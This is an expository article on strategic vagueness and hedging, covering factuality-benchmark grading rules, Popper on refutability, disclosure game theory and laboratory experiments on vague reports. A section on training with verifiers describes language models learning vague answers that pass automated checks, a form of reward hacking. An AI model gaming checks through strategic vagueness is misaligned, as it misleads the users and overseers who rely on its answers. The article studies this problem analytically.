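# Strategic vagueness and hedging as ways to avoid claims that can be checked

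## What makes a claim too vague to refute

Strategic vagueness means making a weak or hedged statement when one could have made an exact one. It helps speakers who would be harmed by a false statement but not by a weak one, such as a company answering a regulator or a forecaster with a reputation to protect. Economists who study such exchanges call the informed party the sender, and the party who reads the statement and acts on it the receiver. A similar incentive arises when developers train a language model by checking its answers automatically and rewarding the ones that pass. The model's score can rise because its answers become more accurate or because they make weaker claims.

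Suppose a regulator asks a car maker on what date it learned that one of its brake parts was faulty. The first warning reached the company on 3 March 2021. Its spokesman knows this, and the regulator employs a checker who can read the company's emails. The spokesman could give any of these answers:

| Answer | Form | What the checker can do |
|---|---|---|
| "On 3 March 2021." | Precise claim | Confirm or refute it from dated emails |
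| "Some time in 2021." | Wide range | Refute it only if the first warning falls outside 2021 |
| "Possibly on 3 March 2021." | Hedge | Ignore "possibly" and grade the date, or take the word literally and refute almost nothing |
| "I don't know." | Abstention | Find no date to grade, and at most dispute the claim of ignorance |
| "Our laboratory confirmed the fault on 18 May 2021, and we wrote to every owner two days later." | Omission of the awkward part | Confirm both dates and find no error |

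Checking every sentence in a text may not reveal what the text leaves out. In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Grice (1975) imagined a teacher who recommends a pupil for a philosophy job by praising the pupil's English and regular attendance at tutorials. These statements may both be true. The reader infers that the pupil is no good at philosophy, but only because a teacher must know more than that. A regulator who has never heard of a warning in March has no similar reason to suspect that it was left out.

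Abstention is just as safe if answers are judged only on truth. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test built around common misconceptions, counts "No comment" as a true answer even when the model has in some sense learned the correct answer. A model that gave this reply to every question would be perfectly truthful by that standard.

Hedged claims are harder to grade, because the grader has to decide whether the hedge changes the claim. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of short questions with one reference answer each, and had a language model grade replies as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Under their rules, hedging a name makes no difference, so a reply that Barack Obama's child may be named James is incorrect. Hedging a number can change the grade. If the reference answer is 120,000 citations, "100k"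 is incorrect, but "around 100k" and "more than 50k" count as not attempted, on the grounds that they neither confirm nor contradict the reference.

The grading of lists of guesses has also changed. Under the original rules, a reply that offered three different pairs of names for Obama's daughters, one of them right, was graded "incorrect". Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, changed this to "not attempted" unless the reply finally settles on one candidate, so that listing guesses would never earn credit. The change also reduced the penalty for doing so. Both versions use a combined score equal to 2c/(2c + 2i + n), where c, i and n are the numbers of correct, incorrect and unattempted answers. An error adds twice as much to the denominator as a non-answer, so the penalty for a list of guesses is roughly half what it was under the older rule. A more recent grading prompt,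 in *Cortex* (2026), a paper on storing context in a model's parameters, groups replies "too vague to make a factual claim" with the refusals but "incomplete" ones with the errors, and leaves the grader to decide which is which.

These rules work as well as they do because the question determines how specific the answer must be. Wei and colleagues required their question writers to ask "what year" or "what date" rather than an ambiguous "when". The answer "2021" is complete if the question asks for a year, but not if it asks for a date. A request for a biography sets no such standard, so a grader needs another way to notice that an answer says too little.

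### A claim as a set of states

Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, take from philosophical logic the idea that a claim picks out the set of possible worlds in which it would be true. In the brake part example, these worlds differ in the date on which the company learned of the fault. "On 3 March 2021" allows one date, "in March 2021" allows 31 and "in 2021" allows 365. A claim is vaguer the more possibilities it allows, and abstaining allows all of them.

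Most of the spokesman's other options work the same way. "A or B" allows every state that A allows and every state that B allows. The sentence about the laboratory is exact about May, but it allows every date up to 18 May as an answer to the regulator's question. A bare "possibly" works differently. In the logic that Jiang and colleagues use, "possibly on 3 March" is true as long as the company learns on that day in at least one of the worlds that the speaker has not ruled out. Taken literally, it restricts what the speaker believes but hardly restricts the date.

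Now let A and B be two claims, with every state in A also in B. Whatever makes A true makes B true as well. The probability of B is the probability of A plus that of the states B adds, and the added part cannot be negative:

P(B) = P(A) + P(B without A) ≥ P(A)

If a checker deducts k points for a false claim and none for a true one, the expected loss is k(1 − P(A)) for a specific claim A and k(1 − P(B)) for a less specific claim B that A implies. B is at least as likely to be true as A, so its expected loss is never larger. Awarding a fixed number of points for any true claim, however detailed, ranks the two claims the same way.

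A retired engineer with a hazy memory might be 60% sure that an event happened on 3 March 2021, 90% sure it happened that month and 99% sure it happened that year. If a false answer loses 10 points, the engineer expects to lose 4 points by naming the day, 1 by naming the month, 0.1 by naming the year and none by saying "at some point". The regulator would rank these answers in the opposite order, with the exact day first.

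The spokesman, by contrast, is certain of the date, so all these answers are sure to pass. The checker therefore gives him no reason to prefer a vague answer or an exact one, and a slight wish to avoid embarrassment is enough to make him choose a vague one. If the checker sometimes rejects true details by mistake, even a speaker with nothing to hide does better to leave details out.

The inequality applies only when the vaguer claim includes the more specific one. "In the summer of 2021" is much vaguer than "on 3 March 2021", but it is false if the event happened on 3 March. To widen an answer safely, a speaker has to keep the original answer within the wider set, and also needs to describe that set in a way people can follow. Jiang and colleagues face this problem of description when they build vaguer answers for a model. If the model most often dates Brexit to 2020, and sometimes to 2019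 or 2016, they add 2019 first even if 2016 comes up more often, because neighbouring years are easier to sum up in a phrase than a scattered set, which is hard to tell apart from everything outside it.

Popper (1957), in *Science*, held that a good theory forbids certain things from happening, and that the more it forbids, the better it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that, in his view, the more informative a theory is, the more testable and the less probable it is. Rewarding claims only for being probable therefore means, other things equal, rewarding them for containing little information.

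### Weak claims and irrefutable ones

The claim that the company learned of the fault "some time in 2021" passes a check against the archive because it is true, though a warning from 2019 would have refuted it. The claim that the company learned of the fault "in good time" passes because no date in the archive can refute it until someone defines "good time".

A prediction that is very likely to come true can still fail, whereas an irrefutable one is compatible with any outcome. People often treat the two as the same. Popper himself does so when he says that soothsayers predict so vaguely that the predictions "can hardly fail: that they become irrefutable". His complaint about psychoanalysis concerns irrefutability. Freud's theory and Alfred Adler's can each explain, with equal ease, a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and a man who gives his life trying to save it.

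Whether a claim is refutable also depends on the check. A check can refute a claim only if at least one of its possible results rules out every state that the claim allows. Suppose the company's archive has lost the day and month of each email and preserves only the year. "In 2021" is as refutable as before, but the false claim "on 7 May 2021" now passes, because the archive cannot distinguish that date from the true one. An archive that showed 2019 would still refute the claim, but only by its year. So a precise claim can be refutable as a whole and still contain details that nobody can test, if it is more specific than the check. An archive with full dates would make those details testable, but it would not make "in good time" refutable.

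A speaker can also change what a claim allows after seeing the result. Some early Marxist predictions were testable and turned out false, and Popper accused Marx's followers of then reinterpreting both the theory and the evidence until the two agreed.

The two ways of avoiding refutation need different remedies. If a claim is weak but testable, the receiver can ask for a narrower range, or pay more for a more precise answer that proves correct. If no result could contradict the claim, more checking of the same sort doesn't help, and the receiver has to get the speaker to say in advance what would count as being wrong.

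### Honest and strategic imprecision

Vagueness is often the right choice. In another of Grice's examples, someone planning a holiday in France asks where a friend lives and is told "Somewhere in the South of France". The answer is less informative than the traveller needs. Grice explains this as a clash between two maxims of cooperative talk: be as informative as the exchange requires, and do not say what you lack evidence for. The traveller concludes that the other person does not know the town.

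Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, recommend the same for language models. Granularity is how specific an answer is, such as a day, a year or a century. If a model's repeated answers about Einstein's birth disagree on the day and month but agree on 1879, it should answer "1879". They prefer this to a hedge because "probably March 10, 1879" leaves the reader unsure whether the doubt is about the day, the month or the year. The opposite fault is to give more detail than the evidence supports, such as naming a day here, which Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) call overcommitment in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*.

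Suppose instead that the person in the French example knows which town it is but would rather the traveller stayed away. The same answer is still true, but the traveller again concludes that the speaker does not know, and this time is wrong. Grice describes this as quietly violating a maxim, which is liable to mislead. He distinguishes it from openly opting out, as someone does by saying that their lips are sealed.

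A checker can't tell from one answer whether a speaker is evasive or ignorant. If one speaker knows the town and another doesn't, but both say "Somewhere in the South of France", the answer and the truth are the same in both cases, and only the speakers' knowledge differs. Any fixed rule therefore treats them alike. Accepting the answer lets the evasive speaker through, while penalizing it also penalizes the ignorant speaker, who can avoid the penalty only by guessing a town or refusing to answer. The checker could assume the worst about whatever a speaker withholds, which is the reasoning behind the result that economists call unraveling, but that would wrong a speaker who has nothing more to disclose. To tell the two apart, the checker needs evidence from outside the answer, such as the same person naming the town to somebody else.

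How specific an answer a language model could have given can only be estimated. Ellinger and Groh draw 20 answers to a question and treat the most specific value on which at least 16 agree as the level of detail that the model can support. This measures confidence, not accuracy, since a model can repeat the same mistake 20 times. A model's vagueness can be called "strategic" without implying a plan if the model could reliably give the more specific answer and its training rewards have made the vaguer one more likely.

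### Training with a verifier

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a verifier checks each of the model's answers and sets its reward, and a training algorithm then makes answers like the accepted ones more likely. The verifier can be a program, a reference answer or a judge model. The algorithm uses only the score, so if a vague answer passes because it contains nothing to contradict, training reinforces it just as it would a well-informed one. Researchers call it reward hacking when the measured reward rises without the behaviour it was meant to encourage.

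GRPO, a common training algorithm, samples several answers to the same prompt, then makes those with above-average reward more likely and those with below-average reward less likely. On an easy question, where exact and vague answers all pass, the rewards are equal and the prompt doesn't make either kind more likely. On a hard question, where exact answers sometimes fail and vague ones pass, the vague ones become more likely, provided the model produces some in its samples.

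A verifier can score a longer text by splitting it into separate claims and computing its factual precision, the share of those claims that evidence supports. Because the score counts only claims the text makes, a writer can raise it by deleting a doubtful claim or by writing only "2021" instead of an exact date they are unsure of.

Coverage counterbalances factual precision by measuring how much of the relevant true information a text contains. It is harder to measure than precision because someone has to decide how much each claim is worth. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, value a claim by how much it narrows the possibilities. If N things of the relevant type exist and the claim fits n of them, its information is 1 − log(n)/log(N). The database Wikidata lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England, so "born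 in London" scores about 0.39 and "born in England" about 0.28. The claim that someone is a person scores zero, although a biography containing only that claim would have a factual precision of 100%. Goren and colleagues add up these values for an edited text and divide by the total for the original draft. The ratio shows how much detail the editing removed, but not whether the draft contained what a reader needed.

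## Senders who may report any true range: the theory

A vague speaker has nothing to fear from a checker who looks only for false statements, but a reader can also ask why a statement says so little. Under certain conditions, that question is enough to make speakers reveal everything they know. Grossman and Milgrom showed this in separate 1981 papers about a salesperson who knows a product's quality and a buyer who does not. *Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2015) explains that the salesperson in these papers can conceal information but not misreport it, because the buyer can verify any report. In Grossman's version, according to *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (Gieczewski and Titova, 2026), the salesperson, or sender, may name any set of possibilities that includes the true one, so a report can be imprecise but not false.

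Suppose a product's quality is a whole number from 0 to 10, and every number is equally likely. The buyer pays a price equal to the quality they expect. The salesperson wants the highest price and pays nothing to make a report. If the quality is 6, the salesperson may report any range that includes 6, such as "6", "6 to 10", "3 to 8" or "0 to 10", the last of which is equivalent to silence. They may not report "7 to 10", because that would be a lie.

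### Why silence unravels

In the simplest case, senders can only report their exact quality or say nothing. If they all say nothing, the buyer expects 5, so every sender with a quality of 6 or more gains by reporting it. The silent senders then have qualities from 0 to 5, which average 2.5, so those with 3, 4 or 5 now gain by reporting. The remaining qualities, 0, 1 and 2, average 1, so senders with 2 report. That leaves 0 and 1, which average 0.5, so senders with 1 report too. Only senders with 0 have no reason to report, since they earn nothing either way.

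Allowing ranges does not change the result. If senders of different qualities make the same report, the buyer pays a price equal to their average quality. This is less than the best sender's quality, so that sender would earn more by reporting the exact number. In equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour, all senders who make the same report must therefore have the same quality.

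That quality must also be the lowest one the report allows. If only senders of quality 6 reported "4 to 8", the buyer would pay 6 for it, and a sender of quality 4 could truthfully report the same range and get 6 instead of 4. The same reasoning applies to reports that nobody makes. If the buyer were willing to pay more than 4 for "4 to 8", a sender of quality 4 would make that report.

So the buyer assumes the lowest value in every range and treats "6 to 10" the same as "6". Vagueness does no harm here and gains the sender nothing. In the brake part example, early knowledge looks worst for the company, so a regulator who reasoned this way would take "some time in 2021" to mean 1 January. A spokesman whose company learned of the fault on 3 March would do better to give that date.

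Full disclosure is possible even when disclosure has a cost, as long as the cost is low. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that, in a model where the cost varies at random, full disclosure can be an equilibrium if and only if no sender ends up worse off after paying the cost than if the market took them for the worst type. For example, a sender who pays 1 to prove a quality of 6 keeps 5, which is better than the 0 they would get if taken for the worst type.

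In some settings, even a small fee for certification prevents full disclosure. The sender in *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) has an exact observation of something that keeps changing, and can conceal its age. As observations get older, the difference in value between one age and the next shrinks until it is smaller than the fee for certifying the date. Senders with fresh observations therefore certify them, while those with stale ones stay silent.

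For the buyer to assume the worst, everyone must also agree on what the worst is. Gieczewski and Titova imagine a centrist incumbent who learns whether a left-wing or a right-wing challenger would suit the voter better, with both equally likely. The incumbent cares only about staying in office. The voter gets 1 from the better-suited challenger, 0 from the other and 0.9 from keeping the incumbent. If the incumbent says nothing, picking either challenger is worth 0.5 on average, so the voter keeps the incumbent.

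In theory, the voter can still learn the truth by taking silence to mean that, say, the right-wing challenger is at least 90% likely to be better. The incumbent would then lose the job by staying silent, and so has nothing to lose by talking. But the incumbent has the same motive for silence whichever challenger is better, so the voter has no good reason to draw that conclusion. Gieczewski and Titova discard any equilibrium that some group of sender types could upset by announcing a joint plan that only they are able and willing to join. In this game, only the equilibrium in which the incumbent stays silent survives.

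Their other example shows how a sender can be exact about one thing and vague about another. A type is high or low (H or L) and also A or B, with all four combinations equally likely. The sender's payoff is

√P(H) − 8(P(A) − ½)²

where P(H) and P(A) are the probabilities that the receiver assigns to H and A. Looking high helps, but revealing anything about A or B hurts. If all senders reveal everything, the high ones get 1 − 2 = −1. If all of them say nothing, each gets about 0.71. If the high ones report "high, and either A or B", they get 1, and no low sender can truthfully join them. The receiver learns what the sender is proud of and nothing about the rest.

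### Receivers who take a range at face value

Real receivers may not be so suspicious. *Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021) uses a model by Hagenbach and Koessler in which some receivers are naive. A naive receiver who reads "6 to 10" guesses the middle of the range, 8, and one who reads nothing guesses the overall average, 5. The other receivers are sophisticated and work out who would send such a report. The sender knows how common each kind is but not which one is reading.

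Let χ be the share of naive receivers, and let the sender report the range from a to b. A sophisticated receiver guesses a and a naive one guesses (a + b)/2, so the average guess is

(1 − χ)a + χ(a + b)/2 = (1 − χ/2)a + (χ/2)b

This rises with both ends of the range. The sender therefore wants the bottom to be the true quality, since anything higher would make the report false, and the top to be the highest value on the scale. For quality 6, the best report is "6 to 10". The table compares this report with other true reports when a quarter of receivers are naive.

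| Report by a sender of quality 6 | Sophisticated guess | Naive guess | Average guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| "6" | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| "6 to 8" | 6 | 7 | 6.25 |
| "6 to 10" | 6 | 8 | 6.5 |
| "5 to 10" | 5 | 7.5 | 5.63 |
| Silence | 0 | 5 | 1.25 |

A sender loses money with both kinds of receiver by lowering the bottom of the range, but raising the top loses nothing with one kind and earns more with the other. Deversi and colleagues illustrate this pattern with a college ranked tenth, which is likely to call itself a "top 10" college. The phrase rules out every worse rank and no better one. By the same logic, a company that learned of a faulty brake part on 3 March would say that it learned "no earlier than March".

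The calculation assumes that sophisticated receivers still take the bottom of the range as the true value, even when some receivers are naive. They do, because if different types of sender shared a report, the best of them would do better with a different one. Suppose senders with a 6 and senders with a 7 both reported "6 to 10". A sophisticated receiver would guess somewhere between 6 and 7. A sender with a 7 could switch to "7 to 10", which no sender with a 6 can truthfully report. That would raise the sophisticated guess to at least 7 and the naive guess from 8 to 8.5.

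The share of naive receivers, χ, affects how much a sender gains from vagueness but not the form of the report. When a sender with a product of quality 6 reports "6 to 10", the average guess is 6 + 2χ, so the range does better than an exact "6" even if only one receiver in a hundred is naive. If none are naive, the two reports do equally well. For any quality q, the gain over an exact report is χ(10 − q)/2, which is largest for the worst products and zero at 10.

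Deversi and colleagues let senders report only unbroken ranges. If any set of numbers were allowed, a sender whose number is 6 could report "6, 9 or 10", and a naive receiver would take the average and guess 8.33. They exclude such reports partly because people rarely make them outside the laboratory, presumably because such an odd list would make even naive receivers suspicious.

Someone who sets the rules might respond by banning ranges, so that senders must be exact or silent. An earlier version of the paper, Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2018), in *Spin Doctors*, works this out for quality spread evenly along a continuous scale. Now the share of naive receivers does change behaviour, because silence is the only place left to hide. On a scale from 0 to 10, let c be the quality at which a sender is indifferent. Speaking earns c. Silence earns 5 from naive receivers and c/2 from sophisticated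 ones, who know that only qualities below c are silent. Setting the two equal gives

c = 5χ + (1 − χ)c/2, so c = 10χ/(1 + χ)

If a quarter of receivers are naive, every sender below 2 stays silent. The cutoff rises to 3.3 if half are naive and to 5 if all are.

The ban hurts sophisticated receivers, who could decode every range but cannot decode silence, and helps naive ones. Deversi and colleagues prove that it improves the average accuracy of guesses whatever the mix of the two types. With a quarter of receivers naive, the mean squared error on this scale is about 2.1 when senders may use ranges and 0.9 when they may not. Under the ban, only senders below the cutoff can mislead naive receivers, whereas ranges let every sender except the very best do so. Some senders of very low quality prefer the ban because silence lets them blend in with slightly better ones. People in the laboratory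 largely follow these predictions.

### When the sender may know nothing

Unraveling can also fail when every receiver is sophisticated. The argument assumed that the buyer knows the seller is informed, and so can take silence only as concealment. Dye (1985) dropped this assumption in a model where senders cannot prove that they know nothing. As Jiang (2019) summarises it in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, the sender may have no evidence, and one who has some can reveal it or pretend to have none.

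On the scale from 0 to 10, suppose the sender has no evidence with probability p. Informed senders stay silent below some cutoff c, and the buyer pays c for silence, because at the cutoff speaking and not speaking must earn the same. The uninformed are worth 5 on average, so they lose 5 − c by being taken for concealers, and what they lose the concealers gain:

p(5 − c) = (1 − p)c²/20

If p is one half, c is about 4.1. If only one sender in ten lacks evidence, c is still about 2.4, so nearly a quarter of informed senders can pass as senders who lack evidence. As p approaches zero, so does c, and unraveling returns.

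In Hart and colleagues' version, a professor negotiates a salary with a dean. The dean knows that similar professors are worth between 0 and 120 and wants to pay as close to the professor's true value as possible. There is a 50% chance that the professor has no evidence and is worth 60 on average. There is a 25% chance of good evidence, such as an accepted paper, in which case the professor is worth 90, and a 25% chance of bad evidence, in which case the professor is worth 30.

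A professor with good evidence shows it and earns 90. One with bad evidence hides it. The dean, facing a professor who shows nothing, therefore pays the average for those two groups:

(50% × 60 + 25% × 30) / 75% = 50

A professor who hides a rejection letter gains 20, and a professor who has nothing to show loses 10. Since the second group is twice as large, the gains and losses cancel out. The dean knows that some silent professors are hiding something and pays all silent professors less because of it, but can't tell which ones are hiding something.

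### What a promise can buy

The dean gains nothing by promising salaries beforehand, even if the promise is lenient towards professors who admit a rejection. Suppose the dean promises x for bad evidence and y for no evidence. A professor with a rejection letter will show it only if x is at least y. But that professor is worth 30 and the one without evidence is worth 60, so the dean would like x to be lower than y. Whenever x is above y, the dean can lower x or raise y and bring at least one salary closer to the true value. The dean therefore does best by paying both the same, and the best common salary is 50, which is what they get without any promise.

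If the dean's loss is the squared difference between salary and value, it averages 150 without a promise. Promising a salary of 55 for bad evidence and 50 for none would raise the average to about 206. The dean would learn exactly who had a rejection letter but would have to pay those people 55, although they are worth 30.

Hart and colleagues prove that this holds for a whole class of situations, which they call evidence games. In an evidence game, an agent (the sender) holds pieces of evidence and chooses which to show to a principal (the receiver), who then sets a reward. The agent always wants a higher reward. The evidence itself is genuine, and the only way to deceive is to imitate somebody who has less of it. Two rules govern who may imitate whom:

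- Every agent can show everything they have.
- If A can pass for B and B can pass for C, then A can pass for C.

Such games usually have several equilibria, some of them implausible. Hart and colleagues show this by splitting the professors with good evidence into two groups. One, with probability 20%, has only good evidence and is worth 102. The other, with probability 5%, has an acceptance and a rejection and is worth 42. Together they still average 90, and the equilibrium described above still exists, with the mixed group showing only the acceptance. But the split adds another equilibrium, in which nobody shows anything and the dean always pays 60. Professors with an acceptance letter don't show it because the dean would assume they were probably hiding a rejection too. The dean never sees evidence against this belief, since nobody shows a letter.

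Requiring equilibria to be truth-leaning rules this out. In a truth-leaning equilibrium, an agent who would do equally well by telling the whole truth tells it, and a principal who receives a report that nobody was expected to make takes it to be the whole truth. A surprise acceptance letter is then worth 102, so professors start producing such letters. The justification is that telling the whole truth has some slight advantage, and that people occasionally do it by accident. Gieczewski and Titova reach the same outcomes using a test against joint deviations by groups of senders, and prove that every truth-leaning equilibrium of an evidence game passes it.

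By the theorem, an evidence game has exactly one truth-leaning outcome, which is also the only best outcome for a principal who can commit to a reward policy in advance. The proof extends the argument about the dean. If one agent imitates another in a truth-leaning equilibrium, the imitated agent must be worth more, since nobody gains by passing for someone worse. To stop the imitation, the principal would have to reward the less valuable agent at least as much as the more valuable one. That puts the rewards in the wrong order, so the principal does better not to separate them.

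Hart and colleagues apply this result to American law, which gives defendants a right to remain silent and forbids the jury to hold their silence against them. In equilibrium the receiver does hold silence against the sender, and the receiver can do no better than equilibrium, so a rule against such inferences cannot help the receiver. An innocent defendant with no evidence to show fares worse than they deserve, like the professor who is worth 60 but earns 50.

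### Where the theorem stops

The theorem requires all senders to rank rewards in the same way. Hart and colleagues illustrate this with two equally likely professors. The first is worth 60 and has no evidence, and the second is worth 30 and has bad evidence. This time the second wants a salary as close as possible to 50, because a higher one brings unwelcome duties. If the dean makes no promise, neither professor shows anything and both get 45, an error of 15 in each case. If the dean promises 30 for bad evidence and 75 for none, the second professor shows the evidence, because 30 is closer to 50 than 75 is. The dean then makes an error of 15 on the first professor and none on the second. The promise must be binding, because a dean who saw no evidence would know that the professor was worth 60 and would want to pay that instead of 75.

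Hancart (2025), in *The (No) Value of Commitment*, builds a similar case in which the agent with more evidence is more averse to gambles. The principal offers a safe middling outcome to anyone who shows the extra evidence, and a lottery between the best and worst outcomes to anyone who doesn't. Hancart also proves that when agents have a finite number of strategies, commitment has no value if the principal's payoff changes smoothly with small changes to the best promised policy. In the lottery example the payoff jumps, because a slightly worse offer makes the agent stop showing evidence.

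The rules about which agents can pass for which others also matter. Suppose values of 0, 1 and 3 are equally likely, and the agent worth 3 cannot present the whole file and can only pass for one of the others. In one equilibrium, this agent passes for the agent worth 0, and both earn 1.5. A principal who could commit would steer the agent worth 3 towards passing for the agent worth 1 instead, which would cut the average squared error by more than half. If 0 can pass for 1 and 1 can pass for 3, but 0 cannot pass for 3, there may be no truth-leaning equilibrium.

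The theorem also requires the principal's expected payoff to change smoothly with the reward and to have a single peak, rising up to the best reward and falling beyond it, whatever the principal believes about the agent. A dean choosing a salary meets these conditions, but an authority that can only approve or reject does not. Jiang (2020), in *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Evidence Games*, considers an aircraft maker that asks the US Federal Aviation Administration to certify a new design. The design is good or bad with equal probability. If it is bad, the maker has evidence of this with probability two-thirds and can hide it. The agency gains 1 by approving a good design and loses 2 by approving a bad one, so it approves only if it is at least two-thirds sure that the design is good.

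If the maker always showed bad evidence, a design shown without any would be good with probability 75%. The agency would approve it, so the maker would have a reason to hide bad evidence. If the maker always hid it, the probability would fall to 50% and the agency would reject every design. Hiding the evidence would then gain nothing, so a truth-leaning maker would show it, which would again give the maker a reason to hide it. No truth-leaning equilibrium therefore exists. In the ordinary equilibria, the agency rejects every design and the maker hides bad evidence at least a quarter of the time.

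If there is a little uncertainty about how lenient the agency is, Jiang's maker always hides the evidence, because hiding it always has some small chance of winning approval. A promise would not help this agency. Makers of bad designs could also show nothing and get whatever chance of approval it promised, and the agency would lose more on them than it gained on the good designs. So in this example an all-or-nothing verdict eliminates the truth-leaning equilibrium, but the conclusion about commitment still holds. Verifiers that pass or fail a model's answer also give all-or-nothing verdicts.

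Finally, the result requires perfectly accurate evidence. Silva (2020), in *The Importance of Commitment Power in Games with Imperfect Evidence*, points out that earlier work on commitment implicitly assumed this, and shows that the result fails without it. This matters in practice because nearly all checkers sometimes make mistakes.

### From withheld evidence to vague statements

In evidence games, the sender chooses which evidence to show, not how to word it, so the professor who hides a rejection letter says nothing vague. A typical case is the hedge fund manager in Jiang's 2019 paper, who trades privately before seeking investors, then shows them the trading record only from a starting date of the manager's choice. Every number is exact and true. But however long the record is, it may leave out earlier losses, so the investors can never be sure they have seen everything.

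Some managers in this model keep early losses in the records they show. If every fund with poor results showed no record, an empty record would look so bad that a fund with only slightly poor results would do better to show those results.

Hart and colleagues also interpret "less evidence" in a way that covers vagueness. In this interpretation, senders differ in what they know rather than in which documents they have. One sender knows that the answer is 2, another knows only that it is 1 or 2, and a third knows only that it is between 1 and 4. A vaguer report then counts as showing less evidence, and a sender who is strategically vague is imitating one who knows less. The sender who knows the answer can pass for either of the others by saying "1 or 2" or "1 to 4".

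The salary example also works this way. On a scale from 0 to 120, the average of 30 is the midpoint of the lower half, 60 is the midpoint of the whole scale, and 90 is the midpoint of the upper half. Hiding bad evidence is then equivalent to saying "somewhere between 0 and 120" when one knows the value is below 60.

A slightly larger example shows how a rational receiver treats ranges when the sender may be ignorant. Let quality be 1, 2, 3 or 4, each equally likely. A third of senders know the exact number, a third know only whether it is in the lower or upper pair, and a third know nothing. The receiver pays the expected quality. In the truth-leaning equilibrium the senders do the following:

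| What the sender knows | What the sender reports | What the receiver pays |
|---|---|---|
| It is 4 | "4" | 4 |
| It is 3 or 4 | "3 or 4" | 3.33 |
| It is 3 | "3 or 4" | 3.33 |
| It is 2 | "2" | 2 |
| It is 1 or 2 | "1 to 4" | 2 |
| It is 1 | "1 to 4" | 2 |
| Nothing | "1 to 4" | 2 |

In Grossman's game the receiver would have paid 3, the bottom of the range, for "3 or 4". Here the receiver pays more, because two-thirds of the people who say it don't know whether it is 3 or 4. The sender who knows that it is 3 exploits this by saying "3 or 4" too. This sender is vague upwards, as in the model with naive receivers. Nobody in this game is naive, but other senders' honest ignorance has the same effect.

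The vague report has to be one that an honest person might make. No sender in this example could know just that the quality is "2 or 3", so a sender who said so would reveal that they were holding something back. A claim that nothing could disprove, such as "in good time", amounts to silence, so the receiver should pay no more after hearing it than if the sender had said nothing.

The commitment theorem applies to this example as well, so the receiver cannot do better by promising extra pay for exact answers. To get a sender who knows that the value is 3 to say so, the receiver would have to pay at least as much for "3" as for "3 or 4", even though the senders who honestly say "3 or 4" have products worth 3.5 on average. But this receiver wants only to pay what the product is worth. A regulator who needs the date of the first warning to decide which cars to recall may gain by promising an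 extra reward for the exact date.

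## Vague reports by people in laboratory games

A sender gains from a wide range only if some receivers take it at face value. In 2017, Deversi and colleagues tested how many do, with 158 participants at a laboratory in Munich. Half were senders and half were receivers, and they kept these roles for 15 rounds.

In each round, a computer drew a whole number from 0 to 5, each equally likely, and showed it only to the sender. The sender sent a message to a randomly chosen receiver, who then guessed the number. A higher guess gave the sender a better chance of winning €8 instead of €1, and a more accurate guess gave the receiver a better chance of winning €8 instead of €1. Both players learned the number and the guess after each round.

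Nobody could send a false message. In the flexible version, which 80 people played, senders could report any unbroken range that included their number, or stay silent. In the precise version, which the other 78 played, they could only report the exact number or stay silent.

### How senders and receivers used ranges

Senders in the flexible version stayed silent a quarter of the time. The table shows what they reported for each number, counting silence as "0 to 5".

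| Sender's number | Average range | Most common message in the last five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 to 4.5 | Silence |
| 1 | 0.5 to 4.7 | Silence |
| 2 | 1.3 to 4.6 | "2 to 5" |
| 3 | 2.6 to 4.7 | "3 to 5" |
| 4 | 3.7 to 4.8 | "4 to 5" |
| 5 | 4.6 to 5.0 | "5" |

The bottom of the range rises with the sender's number, while the top stays close to 5. This upward vagueness is what the theory predicts when some receivers are naive. Some senders needed practice to learn it. Those with a 2 mostly stayed silent in the first five rounds, although "2 to 5" would have led both kinds of receiver to guess higher. In the last five rounds, senders with a 1 stayed silent 14 times and reported "1 to 5" 12 times.

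To compare guesses about different ranges, Deversi and colleagues measured how far up the range each guess lay. The guesses clustered at the bottom of the range, as the model predicts for sophisticated receivers, and at its exact middle, as it predicts for naive ones. On average, receivers guessed 25% of the way up, but the true numbers lay only 13% of the way up. For a message of "1 to 5", that would mean guessing 2 when the true number averaged about 1.5. Receivers had no trouble with messages that gave an exact number.

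The experimenters classed 34 of the 79 receivers as naive, meaning that they guessed the middle in at least 15% of the rounds in which they did not see an exact number. A receiver could reach that threshold with only two or three such guesses, and the 34 include people who were usually sceptical.

Receivers guessed better with experience. Their average guess fell from 32% of the way up the range in the first five rounds to 19% in the last five, though it was still too high. These receivers learned the truth immediately after every guess, which few buyers or regulators do.

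Discussion or a familiar setting may help receivers less. Montero and Sheth (2019), in *Naivety about hidden information*, studied a game in which senders could only reveal or conceal a number from 1 to 5. In one version, two receivers could discuss the sender's silence by computer chat for up to a minute before guessing. Another version presented the game as a story about restaurant owners deciding whether to display a hygiene rating. Receivers in both versions guessed about the same as those who had neither the chat nor the story, and they overestimated the hidden numbers. Senders also made mistakes, since those with middling numbers would have earned more by revealing them more often.

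### What happened when senders had to be exact

Banning ranges made senders disclose less often. They revealed their number 51.5% of the time in the precise version, while senders in the flexible version disclosed something 75% of the time. By the last five rounds of the precise version, senders with a 0 or 1 almost never revealed it, two-thirds of those with a 2 did, and at least 85% of those with a 3, 4 or 5 did. Receivers still guessed slightly too high when senders disclosed nothing, with an average guess of about 1.65 when the hidden number averaged 1.25.

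Receivers can be better informed under the ban even though fewer senders speak, because the lost messages contain very little information. The next table shows what a fully naive receiver would guess if every sender followed the model and senders with a 0 or 1 stayed silent under the ban.

| Number | Message when ranges are allowed | Naive guess | Message under the ban | Naive guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
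| 0 | Silence | 2.5 | Silence | 2.5 |
| 1 | "1 to 5" | 3 | Silence | 2.5 |
| 2 | "2 to 5" | 3.5 | "2" | 2 |
| 3 | "3 to 5" | 4 | "3" | 3 |
| 4 | "4 to 5" | 4.5 | "4" | 4 |
| 5 | "5" | 5 | "5" | 5 |

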